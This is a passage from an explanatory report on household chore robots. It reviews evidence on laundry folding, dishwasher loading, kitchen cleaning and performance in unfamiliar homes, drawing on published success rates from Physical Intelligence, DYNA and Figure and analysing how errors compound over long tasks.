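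Companies then tried to sell folding appliances. Japan's Laundroid cost $16,000, and its maker filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate appeared several times at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas, but was never delivered to a customer. The news site 凤凰网科技 blames high costs and poor reliability. Folding consists almost entirely of handling clothes, so a folding machine can't avoid handling the way a dishwasher does.

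### How a robot learns to fold

Robots now learn to fold laundry mostly from examples. Physical Intelligence has published an unusually detailed account of how it trains its models, whose names all begin with the Greek letter π.

Training starts with teleoperated demonstrations of many different tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, from several kinds of robot, for the model described in *π\*0.6*. They started with a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from images and text on the web. They added a second, smaller network to produce movements and pretrained the combination on the robot data. The result is a vision-language-action model with broad but unreliable skills, which still needs fine-tuning for the particular job. Another group's T-shirt project, *ALOE* (2026), started from only 150 folding demonstrations.

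The model doesn't plan a whole fold in advance. *Household Help*, an explanation of the company's earlier π0 model, describes what happens instead:

1. The model receives the current camera images, an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It starts with 50 random movements and refines them, in several passes, into 50 usable ones.
3. The robot carries out the movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

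According to Physical Intelligence, π0 can issue up to 50 commands a second, so a batch of 50 lasts one second at full speed. The robot in *ALOE* carries out only the first five movements of each batch before the model predicts a new one. Frequent predictions suit cloth because the robot observes the shirt again before it has changed much.

A robot that only copies people tends to compound its mistakes. It makes a small one, such as missing a grasp, and the shirt ends up in a position that no demonstration covered, where the robot is more likely to make a bigger one. Physical Intelligence says in its post on the model *π\*0.6* (2025) that demonstrations alone will easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

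The company's remedy is to train the model further on the robot's own attempts. Sometimes a person watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake, which produces examples of how to recover. The rest of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model improves from the results of its own practice. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot loses one point per time step and a large number of points for failing. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict from the current scene how many more points the robot will lose.

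The developers can then score each short stretch of movement by its advantage:

advantage = points gained or lost during the stretch + predicted value after − predicted value before

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 2,000 steps, a value of −2,000. The robot spends 50 steps flattening a sleeve, and the prediction improves to −1,900. The advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of where it would normally be. If the sleeve slips instead and the prediction worsens to −2,300, the advantage is −350. Measuring progress during the task is useful because the mistake that ruins a fold may come long before the fold visibly fails, and a single score at the end wouldn't identify it.

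During training, each movement is labeled as having a positive or negative advantage, and the model learns from both kinds. When the robot is in use, the developers always ask the model for movements with a positive advantage.

For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of 300 attempts, split across four robots, with no human corrections. The success rate rose above 90% in the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by half over both rounds. Each attempt had a limit of 200 seconds, so the practice took at most about 33 hours of robot time, or about eight hours per robot. A chess program can practice on millions of games, so this is very little, and it suggests that practice on real robots is feasible once pretraining has taught the robots most of the skill. People still had to judge the attempts and reset the clothes.

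People outside well-funded companies have also used this approach. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes how an independent researcher combined a vision-language-action model with reinforcement learning for a garment-folding contest. The system came first of 62 teams in simulation and second in the final on real robots. Larchenko built it under time pressure and doesn't claim to know which parts were necessary.

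### What 95% success covers

Rivière and Denain give Physical Intelligence's success rates as 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items like jeans. Both figures come from the company's own tests, which used two arms fixed beside a table. In the tests on T-shirts and shorts, the robot had to take one item from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it within 200 seconds.

The 75% success rate for harder laundry seems to be for button-up shirts, not jeans. Amin and colleagues trained the model on 11 types of item, including jeans, socks and underwear, but measured success only on a button-up shirt, one of the most difficult, with a limit of 500 seconds. The average across a real basket could therefore be higher than 75%. It could also be lower than the individual scores suggest, because someone has to button the shirts first.

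Whether a 95% success rate per T-shirt is good enough depends on whether the chore is folding one shirt or a whole load. In a load of 20, the robot would misfold one on average. If failures are independent, the chance that it folds all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, far below the nine in ten a dependable chore robot needs. But a badly folded T-shirt is a much smaller nuisance than a broken plate, and an owner might not mind refolding it.

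The company also had the robot fold 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not trained in. Amin and colleagues say it ran for more than two hours without interruption, or about two and a half minutes per item. This is good evidence that the skill isn't tied to particular shirts or a particular table. But the company chose which run to show, and one long run isn't enough to establish a success rate.

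A test at a working laundromat is more informative in some ways, because customers decide what goes in the basket. Weave, a company that builds laundry robots, used a Physical Intelligence model at a customer's site in San Francisco to fold T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers of many sizes. Remote staff stepped in when a fold went wrong, according to Weave's account in Physical Intelligence (2026). Adding Weave's data to the pretraining halved the number of interventions per load. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said the robot ran by itself 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

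That leaves a person in control for nearly five minutes of every hour. A laundry business can accept this because one remote worker can look after several robots, but a robot that depends on teleoperation isn't doing the chore unattended.

### Two hundred thousand towels

The highest success rates come from companies whose robots fold the same item all day. In 2025 DYNA Robotics, a Californian start-up, had a pair of robot arms take cloth napkins from a stack, fold each one four times and put it in a bin. According to company figures that Pierce (2025) reports in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, the arms folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help and a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures.

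DYNA puts the robot's speed at 60% of a person's, which seems generous to the robot. The robot folded 850 napkins a day, or one about every 102 seconds, so DYNA's figure implies that a person would need about a minute for each. Most people could probably fold a napkin in about 15 seconds, unless the fold was very intricate.

DYNA later took on paying customers. Rivière and Denain report that its robot folded over 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels passed a quality check. They consider DYNA's record the strongest evidence of sustained work outside a laboratory. According to heise online, DYNA's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses.

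A French company, Gobano Robotics, has since reported a similar result. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) describes an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, where Gobano says its robot folded white towels with a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's output. That would match about 12 hours of human work. Gobano says the robot detects and corrects many of its own mistakes, which a robot needs to do to work unsupervised.

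A robot's 99% on towels doesn't show that it would reach 99% on a family's laundry. A hotel's towels are rectangles of similar size and fabric, and they all need the same fold. A robot can practise that fold thousands of times, and the laundry can arrange its table, lighting and stacks to suit the machine. A household basket might contain a child's sock, a hooded top and a shirt with one sleeve inside out, and each needs a different approach. Physical Intelligence's result fell from 95% to 75% when only the kind of garment changed.

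DYNA has also worked on clothes. Rivière and Denain say an improved model folds about 40 shirts an hour, in different fabrics and sizes, including clothes it had not encountered before. But the commercial work they describe involved only towels and napkins.

As the items get harder, speed falls in much the same way. The first two rows are the companies' own figures, and the rest come from Rivière and Denain.

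| Item | Robot | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform towels | Gobano | 68% of a worker's output |
| Napkins | DYNA | 60% |
| Towels | Physical Intelligence, Figure | About five times slower |
| Jeans | Physical Intelligence | At least ten times slower |
| Inside-out T-shirt | Physical Intelligence | About twenty times slower |

Even at two and a half minutes an item, a robot would fold a household load of 20 items in 50 minutes, about as long as the next load might spend in the washing machine.

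### Grippers and touch

A robot with the wrong gripper can't do some laundry tasks, however good its model is. Physical Intelligence tried a set of household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson. The hardest laundry challenge was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt it because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, though a narrower one might work.

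The robot learned to turn a sock inside out with about eight hours of data, a task the company describes as quite difficult because of the gripper's shape. Across all the challenges the robot attempted, from socks to greasy pans, its average success rate was 52%, although the company says it hadn't tried to maximize that rate.

It is less clear whether robots need a sense of touch. When people feel cloth slip, they tighten their grip without thinking. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors and work entirely by sight. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected tasks such as inserting a key to need a sense of force, but that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

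Touch may still help with cloth. *ALOE* counts a grasp as a failure if the gripper closes on nothing or picks up several layers. A person can tell one layer from two by rubbing the cloth between finger and thumb, but a camera sees only the top layer. None of the work covered here tests whether touch helps by training the same folding model with and without touch sensors.

A company that builds a better hand may also find that the old training no longer works with it. Fung warns that physical skills can't be installed on a new robot like an app, because its joints, cameras and balance may all be different. But TokenFeed reports that Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The company says people did about as well on their first try at controlling the same arms. If the result holds for other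 garments, developers could improve the hardware without collecting all their data again.

### From hamper to drawer

A robot that folds well still leaves the rest of the laundry to a person. In July 2025, Figure's chief executive posted a video of a humanoid doing laundry in his home and said nobody was teleoperating it. Digital Trends wrote that the robot might not be ready to choose a wash cycle or decide which buttons to press.

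DYNA has shown the longest sequence so far. In September 2026 it introduced Taku, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. 世界新聞網's *北加華人新創推出「洗衣服」AI機器人 會洗衣、烘乾、折毛巾* describes a company video in which Taku moves between the washers, dryers, folding table and shelves of a commercial laundry room. DYNA says Taku can run the room for up to an hour without help. One laundry cycle involves about 79 steps and 13 decisions, such as whether to stop folding when a dryer finishes.

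To finish a 79-step cycle nine times in ten, a robot that couldn't recover from mistakes would need to succeed at about 99.87% of the steps. At 99% per step, it would finish fewer than half of its cycles. Taku therefore has to recover from mistakes, and DYNA says it picks up dropped towels and presses a button again if the first press fails. The company's claims, which ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) repeats, don't include a success rate for the full cycle.

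Put together, the demonstrations cover much of the chore, but with different robots in different places.

| Step | Closest demonstration | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gather dirty clothes | A Physical Intelligence robot put clothes into a laundry basket in unfamiliar homes | It often needed more than one try |
| Sort them | None from the robots described here | Separating colours and fabrics, reading care labels |
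| Load and start the washer | Taku, in a commercial laundry room | Unfamiliar machines, choosing a programme for mixed clothes |
| Empty the dryer | Taku, and Physical Intelligence's π0 after fine-tuning | A published success rate |
| Hang clothes up | None from the robots described here | Grippers that fit inside sleeves |
| Fold | Several robots, with the best results on towels | Reliable folding of a mixed basket |
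| Put away | Taku, which put towels on shelves | Drawers and wardrobes, and knowing whose socks are whose |

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding "validated in lab" because robots had shown most of the skills needed on simple items, but no company had commercially deployed a robot to fold the full range of ordinary clothes.

The evidence since then supports a higher rating for commercial towels, which robots now fold for paying customers in a limited range of businesses. There is less reason to change the rating for household clothes. In August, 凤凰网科技 reported that some new home robots still needed several minutes per garment and might fail on unfamiliar types. Fung wrote in October that no robot could reliably handle the whole process, from carrying the basket to folding and ironing.

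Folding laundry therefore counts as a chore that robots have demonstrated fairly convincingly, but none of these robots has done every chore in the table in one home.

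## Robots loading dishwashers and cleaning kitchens

Dishes are hard for a robot to load, even though they keep their shape and so avoid the main difficulty of laundry. According to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a robot often has to separate a plate from a stack, turn it round or pass it from one hand to the other before putting it in the rack. Slippery and fragile items need a precise grip. The robot has to place items in the rack to within about a centimetre, and every load is different.

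In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson guessed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres. That is enough for folding a towel, but a plate placed 3 centimetres off will hit the dishwasher rack's prongs or land in the wrong slot. Holson thought the limit came more from the teleoperation than from the models, and pointed to one company whose robots were already accurate to less than a centimetre.

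Many of the chores people most want robots to do involve water, and most robots aren't built for it. Holson wrote that even wetting a sponge at a sink probably requires splash-resistant hands or a lot of spare ones.

Clear tumblers are hard for a robot to locate because much of what its camera records is the worktop behind them, which leaves their edges faint and their distance hard to judge. Plates also need different amounts of cleaning, since fresh sauce rinses off but sauce that has dried overnight may need scrubbing. Dishwashers differ from home to home in where the prongs are, where the detergent goes and which button starts the wash.

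### Figure's dishwasher demonstrations

In 2025 Figure taught its Helix model, which could already fold towels and sort packages, to load a dishwasher. The company says this took new data but no new algorithms. The robot separated stacked plates and loaded them in order. It picked up a glass with one hand, turned it and placed it with the other. It also recovered from missed grasps and collisions, though Figure gave no success rate.

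*US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a more ambitious video that followed on 27 January 2026. In the video, a humanoid walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across a full-sized kitchen and stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports 61 actions in four minutes, without anyone controlling the robot or resetting the scene. When its hands are full, the robot shuts a drawer with its hip and raises the dishwasher door with its foot.

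Walking makes the job harder because lifting a stack of bowls shifts the robot's balance, and each step changes what it can reach. Figure divides the work among three neural networks that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and sets the next goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. The second turns camera images and touch signals into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. The third keeps the robot steady and updates its commands 1,000 times a second. Cameras in the robot's palms capture objects that its hands hide from the head camera, and its fingertip sensors detect a force of three grams.

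Figure published no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out. The dishes were plastic. Rivière and Denain add that the robot handled only larger items, not forks or knives, and that Figure had not yet shown it in other kitchens, though it later tested its robots in unfamiliar homes. They estimate that the robot was roughly 40% slower than a person, which is quick for a household robot.

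Leaving out the cutlery makes the task much easier. Forks and knives are thin, lie flat and tangle together, and a family dinner can easily dirty a dozen of them. Rivière and Denain mention a robot from another company, Sunday, that has handled cutlery, but at no more than a quarter of human speed.

### The greasy pan, the sandwich and the key

Holson's September post challenged robotics companies to complete 15 tasks in five groups, including the shirt-hanging task that Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't do because its gripper was too wide. To win, a robot had to work autonomously in an uncut video at normal speed, and it could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He expected companies to complete the easiest tasks within a month or two and the hardest within a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months, according to Scientific American.

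Three of its December 2025 results involved the kind of skill a kitchen robot needs. The robot washed a greasy pan with a sponge and water. It made a peanut butter sandwich, scooping with a knife and spreading without tearing the bread. It turned a key in a lock. Most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new data each. The company says the robot acted autonomously in all the videos, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

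Holson told Scientific American that a robot without force sensors can judge pressure using a camera on its wrist, which shows the knife bending and the bread squashing. When the robot grips a plate, the camera shows the rubber on its fingers squashing instead.

The average success rate of 52% counts only finished tasks. Physical Intelligence also reports average progress of 72%, a measure that gives credit for part of a task. If a successful attempt counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts must have averaged about 42%:

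0.52 × 100% + 0.48 × 42% ≈ 72%

On average, the failures therefore left more than half of the task undone. The comparison model without robot pretraining completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

The gap between the two models shows how much pretraining speeds up learning, but it doesn't show that the robot is reliable. Physical Intelligence itself describes the robot's performance on these tasks as "often not consistent". A robot that fails nearly half the time is no use in a kitchen, though more practice might help, as it did with T-shirts.

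Holson had asked for a robot to take a keyring dropped into its hand and line up the right key without putting the keyring down, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up off a table. In his follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson listed a strict one-handed version of the task as still unclaimed. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks.

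Several readers complained to Holson that the cleaning was "performative", with the robot waving a sponge around rather than getting things clean. He responded with a harder test, in which a robot must wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue. This is closer to what an owner would care about, since a robot can scrub a pan and still leave it greasy.

Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make one of these robots fail. He estimated that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data as the one before. At that rate, a task that took nine hours of data would need 90 hours for the first step and 900 for the second.

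### How errors add up over a long chore

Cleaning up after dinner combines many such skills, and a robot that can't repair its mistakes has to get every action right. If each of the 61 actions in Figure's video succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, such a robot has about a 54% chance of finishing the whole sequence (0.99⁶¹). At 99.9% per action, the chance is about 94%. To finish nine times in ten, the standard for a dependable chore robot, it could fail only about one action in 580.

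This is why the number of attempts behind a video matters. A robot that succeeded at only 95% of its actions would finish the sequence about once in 23 tries. At four minutes a try, a company could film that many in an afternoon, including time to put the dishes back, and publish the best one. Nothing suggests that Figure did this, but the video alone can't rule it out.

A robot's chance of completing all 61 actions depends heavily on whether it can repair its errors. The table shows that chance for a robot that can repair none of them and for one that can repair nine in ten.

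| Success rate per action | No errors repaired | Nine in ten errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 54% |
| 99% | 54% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 99% |

Repairing 90% of its errors helps a robot as much as making 90% fewer errors. If a robot could repair every error, even a 90% success rate per action would be good enough, because it would need only about seven extra attempts over the whole chore. Figure says its demonstration included "implicit error recovery" but doesn't say how often the robot needed it.

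Trying again helps only if the robot notices that something went wrong and does something different. Many robot models respond only to what their cameras show at that moment. After a missed grasp, the scene looks much as it did before, so the robot may keep making the same mistake. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory would help Physical Intelligence's robots stop repeating mistakes. The robots had to pick up flat objects such as chopsticks from a table at an unfamiliar height and, in another task, open a fridge without knowing which way the door opened.

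When the robot failed, a person stepped in and showed it a better way. The researchers trained the model on these corrections and kept the failed attempt in the model's short-term memory. The robot learned to change its grasp height or try the other side of the door. A model trained on the same corrections without memory was much less able to change its approach.

A robot can't fix a broken glass by trying again, and someone has to clear away the pieces before the chore can continue. Suppose a household uses eight glasses a day and the robot handles each one twice, once to load it and once to put it away. If the robot breaks one glass in every thousand it handles, the household loses one about every two months. At one in a hundred, it loses one about every six days. Better recovery from errors would not change either figure, so the robot has to avoid breaking glasses. Figure removed this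 error, the most important one here, by using plastic dishes.

Some errors also go unnoticed. Putting a dirty plate back in the cupboard doesn't alert the robot the way a dropped object or failed grasp would, and the owner may not find out until the next meal.

### Cleaning a whole kitchen

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed whether robots could clean a kitchen after a meal. They didn't require it to be spotless, only visibly clean, but the robot had to use ordinary cloths, brushes and sprays. They divided the job into three subtasks:

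- load the dirty dishes into a dishwasher and start it
- clean items and store them in cabinets and drawers
- remove visible debris from the cooking surfaces

No robot could do all three. Figure had the most complete dishwasher demonstration. Physical Intelligence's robots had moved dirty items to the sink, wiped surfaces and put utensils away, and the company said some of this took place in homes that weren't in the training data, though it didn't claim this for washing the pan. Loki Robotics had robots cleaning campuses and offices, and had shown some dishwasher loading, but there was little public data on how well they performed.

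Rivière and Denain rated the whole task "significant limits in lab". They thought loading the dishwasher and cleaning the counters were each close to the next category, "validated in lab", but no single robot had combined all the parts of the task. No one had tested robots with a nearly full dishwasher or with different amounts of food residue. Apart from dishwashers, robots had done little with kitchen appliances beyond simple actions such as closing a microwave.

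Physical Intelligence published a more complete demonstration on 3 March. In a clean-up task, its robot put things away in the fridge, wiped the counters, washed dishes with soap and running water, and placed them in a drying rack. The long tasks, which also included making a grilled cheese sandwich, took up to 15 minutes.

Physical Intelligence argues that as robots' individual skills improve, keeping track of the whole job becomes the harder problem. A robot has to remember whether it has added soap, whether it has washed both sides of a plate and which counters it has wiped. Processing 15 minutes of video before every movement would be far too slow, so the company's model keeps only recent video and a short written summary of what it has done, updated as it works. After the robot puts away three bowls, for instance, the summary can record where they are and leave out their colours.

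Torne and colleagues found that the robot needed both kinds of memory. It lost track of earlier steps without the written summary, and without the video it could get stuck washing the same plate indefinitely because it couldn't track how long it had been washing.

This demonstration weakens the main reason for the February rating, since one robot washed dishes, put things away and wiped the counters in the same job. However, it washed the dishes by hand instead of using a dishwasher. Hand washing is useful for pots and in homes without a dishwasher, but in other homes it mostly does work that a dishwasher already does well.

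The tests were also small, with ten runs of each task or recipe. Even ten successes out of ten would not establish a 90% success rate, because a robot that succeeds only 74% of the time would complete all ten runs in about one of every 20 sets. Torne and colleagues say they used unfamiliar kitchens for a related test, in which the robot fetched ingredients and cookware for a recipe, but they don't say whether they did for the clean-up.

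Companies report that their robots have loaded a dishwasher and cleaned up a kitchen, so both chores count as demonstrated. The evidence is weaker than for folding laundry, because no robot has done either chore for paying customers on a scale comparable to the 200,000 towels that DYNA's robot folded.

Later demonstrations show robots doing more kinds of chores but give little evidence of reliability. In April the Chinese company UniX AI released a promotional video of Panther, a wheeled robot with two arms, cleaning countertops and cooking breakfast. Live Science's *This humanoid robot does all your housework for you* reports that Panther also cleaned a kitchen in early tests, but gives no success rates.

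Physical Intelligence's newer model, *π0.7*, is more relevant to the problem that kitchens differ. The company says the model can follow instructions for multi-stage tasks with various kitchen appliances in places it has not seen before (Physical Intelligence, 2026). It attributes this to the model recombining skills from different tasks, so a robot might be able to use an appliance it was not trained on. So far, the company describes the results as only "the first signs" of such an ability.

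## Robots doing chores in homes they have never seen

A robot that can clean only the kitchen it trained in would make a poor product. If its maker had to collect ten hours of demonstrations in each customer's home, a thousand customers would require 10,000 hours, plus another ten whenever one of them moved. A dependable chore robot needs a lot of transfer, which means success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data.

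Factory robots need much less transfer to new settings because their surroundings stay the same. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where an earlier Figure robot put more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in place for welding. BMW also improved the plant's 5G coverage and added safety barriers, which few households would do for a robot.

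Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) points out that a robot in a new home has to pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even if it has never seen that spoon or plate. It also has to know where things belong, for example that dirty clothes go in the hamper and not on the bed.

### A hundred places to learn from

Physical Intelligence built its π0.5 model, released in April 2025, to work in new places rather than to learn difficult new skills. The company took mobile robots into homes that were not in the training data and had them put dishes in the sink, make beds and clear bedroom floors.

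Only about 400 hours of the training data came from the kind of mobile robot used in these tests. The rest included data from other robots, pictures and text from the web, and recordings of people talking a robot through a chore. The company then trained versions of the model that each left out one source. In one test, the robot had to put specific objects into a drawer, and it hadn't trained on objects of those kinds.

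| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 94% |
| Without web data | 74% |
| Without the company's older data from other kinds of robot | 49% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many other places | 31% |

The data from the stationary robots included no examples of moving around a home, but it came from many different homes. Leaving it out lowered the model's performance the most, which suggests that training on a variety of homes matters a great deal.

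Physical Intelligence also varied the number of places in the training data. Performance rose steadily as places were added, and with about 100 the model did nearly as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. This is encouraging because a company can easily afford to collect data in 100 homes. But the model trained in the test homes made mistakes too, so matching it doesn't make a robot reliable. Most of the errors that remained with 100 places probably had little to do with the home being new.

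The π0.5 success rates also include partial credit for unfinished chores, since they average measures such as the share of objects put in the right place.

### Figure's 30 rented homes

Figure published a stricter test on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026), its chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and linked to a write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Helix 2.5 succeeds the model in Figure's dishwasher video.

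The humanoid had three chores, and Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules.

| Chore | When it counted as finished | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Each towel is in the basket, folded so that its corners meet to within an inch | 3 minutes per towel |
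| Make the bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet are in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

The robot got no credit for partly completing a chore. If a person had to step in for safety, Figure stopped the trial and counted it as a failure. Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, crumpled the towels and messed up the bedding, and did not return anything to a fixed starting position.

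Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiment. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these items appeared in the data used to teach the chores. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces were the ones already in each home.

Figure describes the test as zero-shot, meaning that the robot had no further training for the new setting. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using data from other places. It kept each version unchanged in all 30 homes. To add a fourth chore, such as loading the dishwasher, Figure would presumably have to collect more data, though perhaps only once for all its customers.

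### 237 successes in 420 trials

Figure also ran the same trials with a version of the model that had no pretraining and learned only from the fine-tuning data. The full model had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, copies the counts from Figure's chart.

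| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The difference is too small to matter.

With a 56% success rate, a robot that did 14 chores a week would fail at about six of them. At 95%, it would fail less than once a week on average, and about half of all weeks would have no failures.

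The robot did worst at tidying toys, probably because that chore gave it the most chances to fail. If failures are independent, a 40% chance of clearing all 14 toys means about a 94% chance with each toy (0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4). The same calculation for four towels gives about 89% per towel. The robot may have been better with individual toys than with individual towels, even though it scored lower on the toy chore as a whole.

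This also means that some of the 183 failures may have been fairly harmless. A parent might be happy with a robot that picked up 13 toys and missed the last one. In other trials, a person may have had to stop the robot because it was about to hurt someone or break something. The kinds of failure matter as much as their number, because a robot that needs stopping even occasionally can't work unattended.

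Figure released about four hours of video with the results, which is much harder to stage than a four-minute clip. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot missed its first grasp of one object and tried again from another angle. It folded four towels with almost no mistakes but took more than five minutes. The video can't include every success, because at that pace the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours.

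Helix 2.5 is the best evidence described here that a robot can finish whole chores in unfamiliar homes. It is still far from being a dependable chore robot. Its success rate is too low, and the test included no dishes and no laundry beyond folding towels. Figure itself says that general-purpose humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that a robot used daily would have to be safe around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

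### How much the pretraining explains

The comparison is well designed because the two versions had the same architecture, fine-tuning data and test conditions, and Infobae reports that the evaluations were blind. With 140 trials per chore for each version, chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 8% and 56%.

But the test compares Index with no pretraining at all, which few developers would choose. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, and Physical Intelligence's models all started from networks already trained on images and text. The test therefore doesn't show how much better Index is than the pretraining that companies already use.

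Figure made one comparison with Helix 02. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on the same task with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it. This comparison is more relevant to the choice developers face, but it covers only one task.

Pretraining could also have given the model some practice at the test chores. Figure invites people to film themselves making beds and folding laundry for Index. No test chore makes up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, but in a dataset this large, 1.9% can still be a lot of data. The check for repeated objects, as Infobae describes it, covered only the fine-tuning data, so a common toy or towel from the test might also have appeared in Index.

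This makes the test better evidence about how robots handle new homes than about how they handle new chores. It doesn't undermine the result, because a company selling household robots would want its training data to include as many beds and towels as possible.

### Filming people instead of robots

To make up for the shortage of robot data, companies mostly pay people to teleoperate robots, sometimes in "data factories" where many operators repeat chores all day. The data is very useful because it records exactly what the robot's joints did, but collecting it is slow. A thousand robots working eight hours each would produce 8,000 hours of data per day.

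Index is far larger because it needs no robots. Contributors film their own work with a phone app or wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Physical Intelligence trained its shirt-folding model on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations in total.

Figure first tried to buy data, according to its *Introducing Index*, but sellers couldn't provide enough volume, variety or quality, so the company built an app. By the time of that announcement, the app had 44,000 weekly active users, and contributors in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, or a little under a dollar per video. By September the app had more than 86,000 weekly active users, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*.

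Software first filters out poor footage, and staff look for contributors who are trying to cheat the filters. Figure then removes clips that closely resemble ones it already has, adjusts the balance between tasks, and adds written descriptions. It says every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 different objects and 116 different environments.

Those 116 environments are about as many as π0.5 needed to do nearly as well in new homes as in familiar ones. At the September rate, people upload 1,000 hours of video in about half an hour. If the number of environments were all that mattered, the problem of unfamiliar homes would be nearly solved.

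But a video of a person folding a towel shows a human hand, which has different joints from a robot's and much better skin, and it doesn't record how hard the fingers press. The robot has to work out which of its own movements would have the same effect.

Companies disagree about what enables robots to do chores in homes they have never seen. Physical Intelligence found that, without pretraining, its model represented footage of people and footage of robots separately. With training on more varied robot data, the representations began to overlap and the model did better on transfer tests. This suggests that a model needs varied robot data before it can learn much from footage of people. Figure instead pretrained Helix 2.5 on human behaviour alone, then fine-tuned it for each chore. The companies used different robots and tasks, so both could be right. If Figure's approach works more widely,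 it will be much cheaper, because phones can record human behaviour and cost less than robots.

Figure earlier planned to collect video through Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms entirely from video filmed from a person's point of view. Walking around a chair is much easier to copy from video than gripping it.

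### Simulation

Companies also train robots in simulation, where practice is faster. Figure trained the part of Helix 02 that controls balance and movement entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 environments at once. It varied the conditions widely, a method called domain randomisation. A robot that can stay upright on thousands of simulated floors with different amounts of grip should also be able to stay upright on a real one.

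This works well for balance, partly because the maker knows the robot's weight, joints and motors precisely, but the maker knows much less about a customer's duvet. For a robot to practise bed-making, the simulator also has to predict how the fabric will stretch, bunch up and catch on the mattress, and the robot may learn a trick that works only on simulated cloth. Varying the simulated conditions helps only if some of them resemble a real duvet.

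Some companies rely much more heavily on simulation. According to Epoch AI, SkildAI pretrains its models on huge simulations of many kinds of robot, while 1X uses a model that generates video to work out a robot's movements. A video model could learn how cloth behaves without anyone programming the physics, though it could also generate a realistic-looking towel that doesn't move as a real one would.

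### The scaling law

Figure's most ambitious claim is that it can predict how much it would gain from additional human video. Developers of language models have long relied on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of data or computation used in training. They help a company decide whether a much larger training run is worth paying for.

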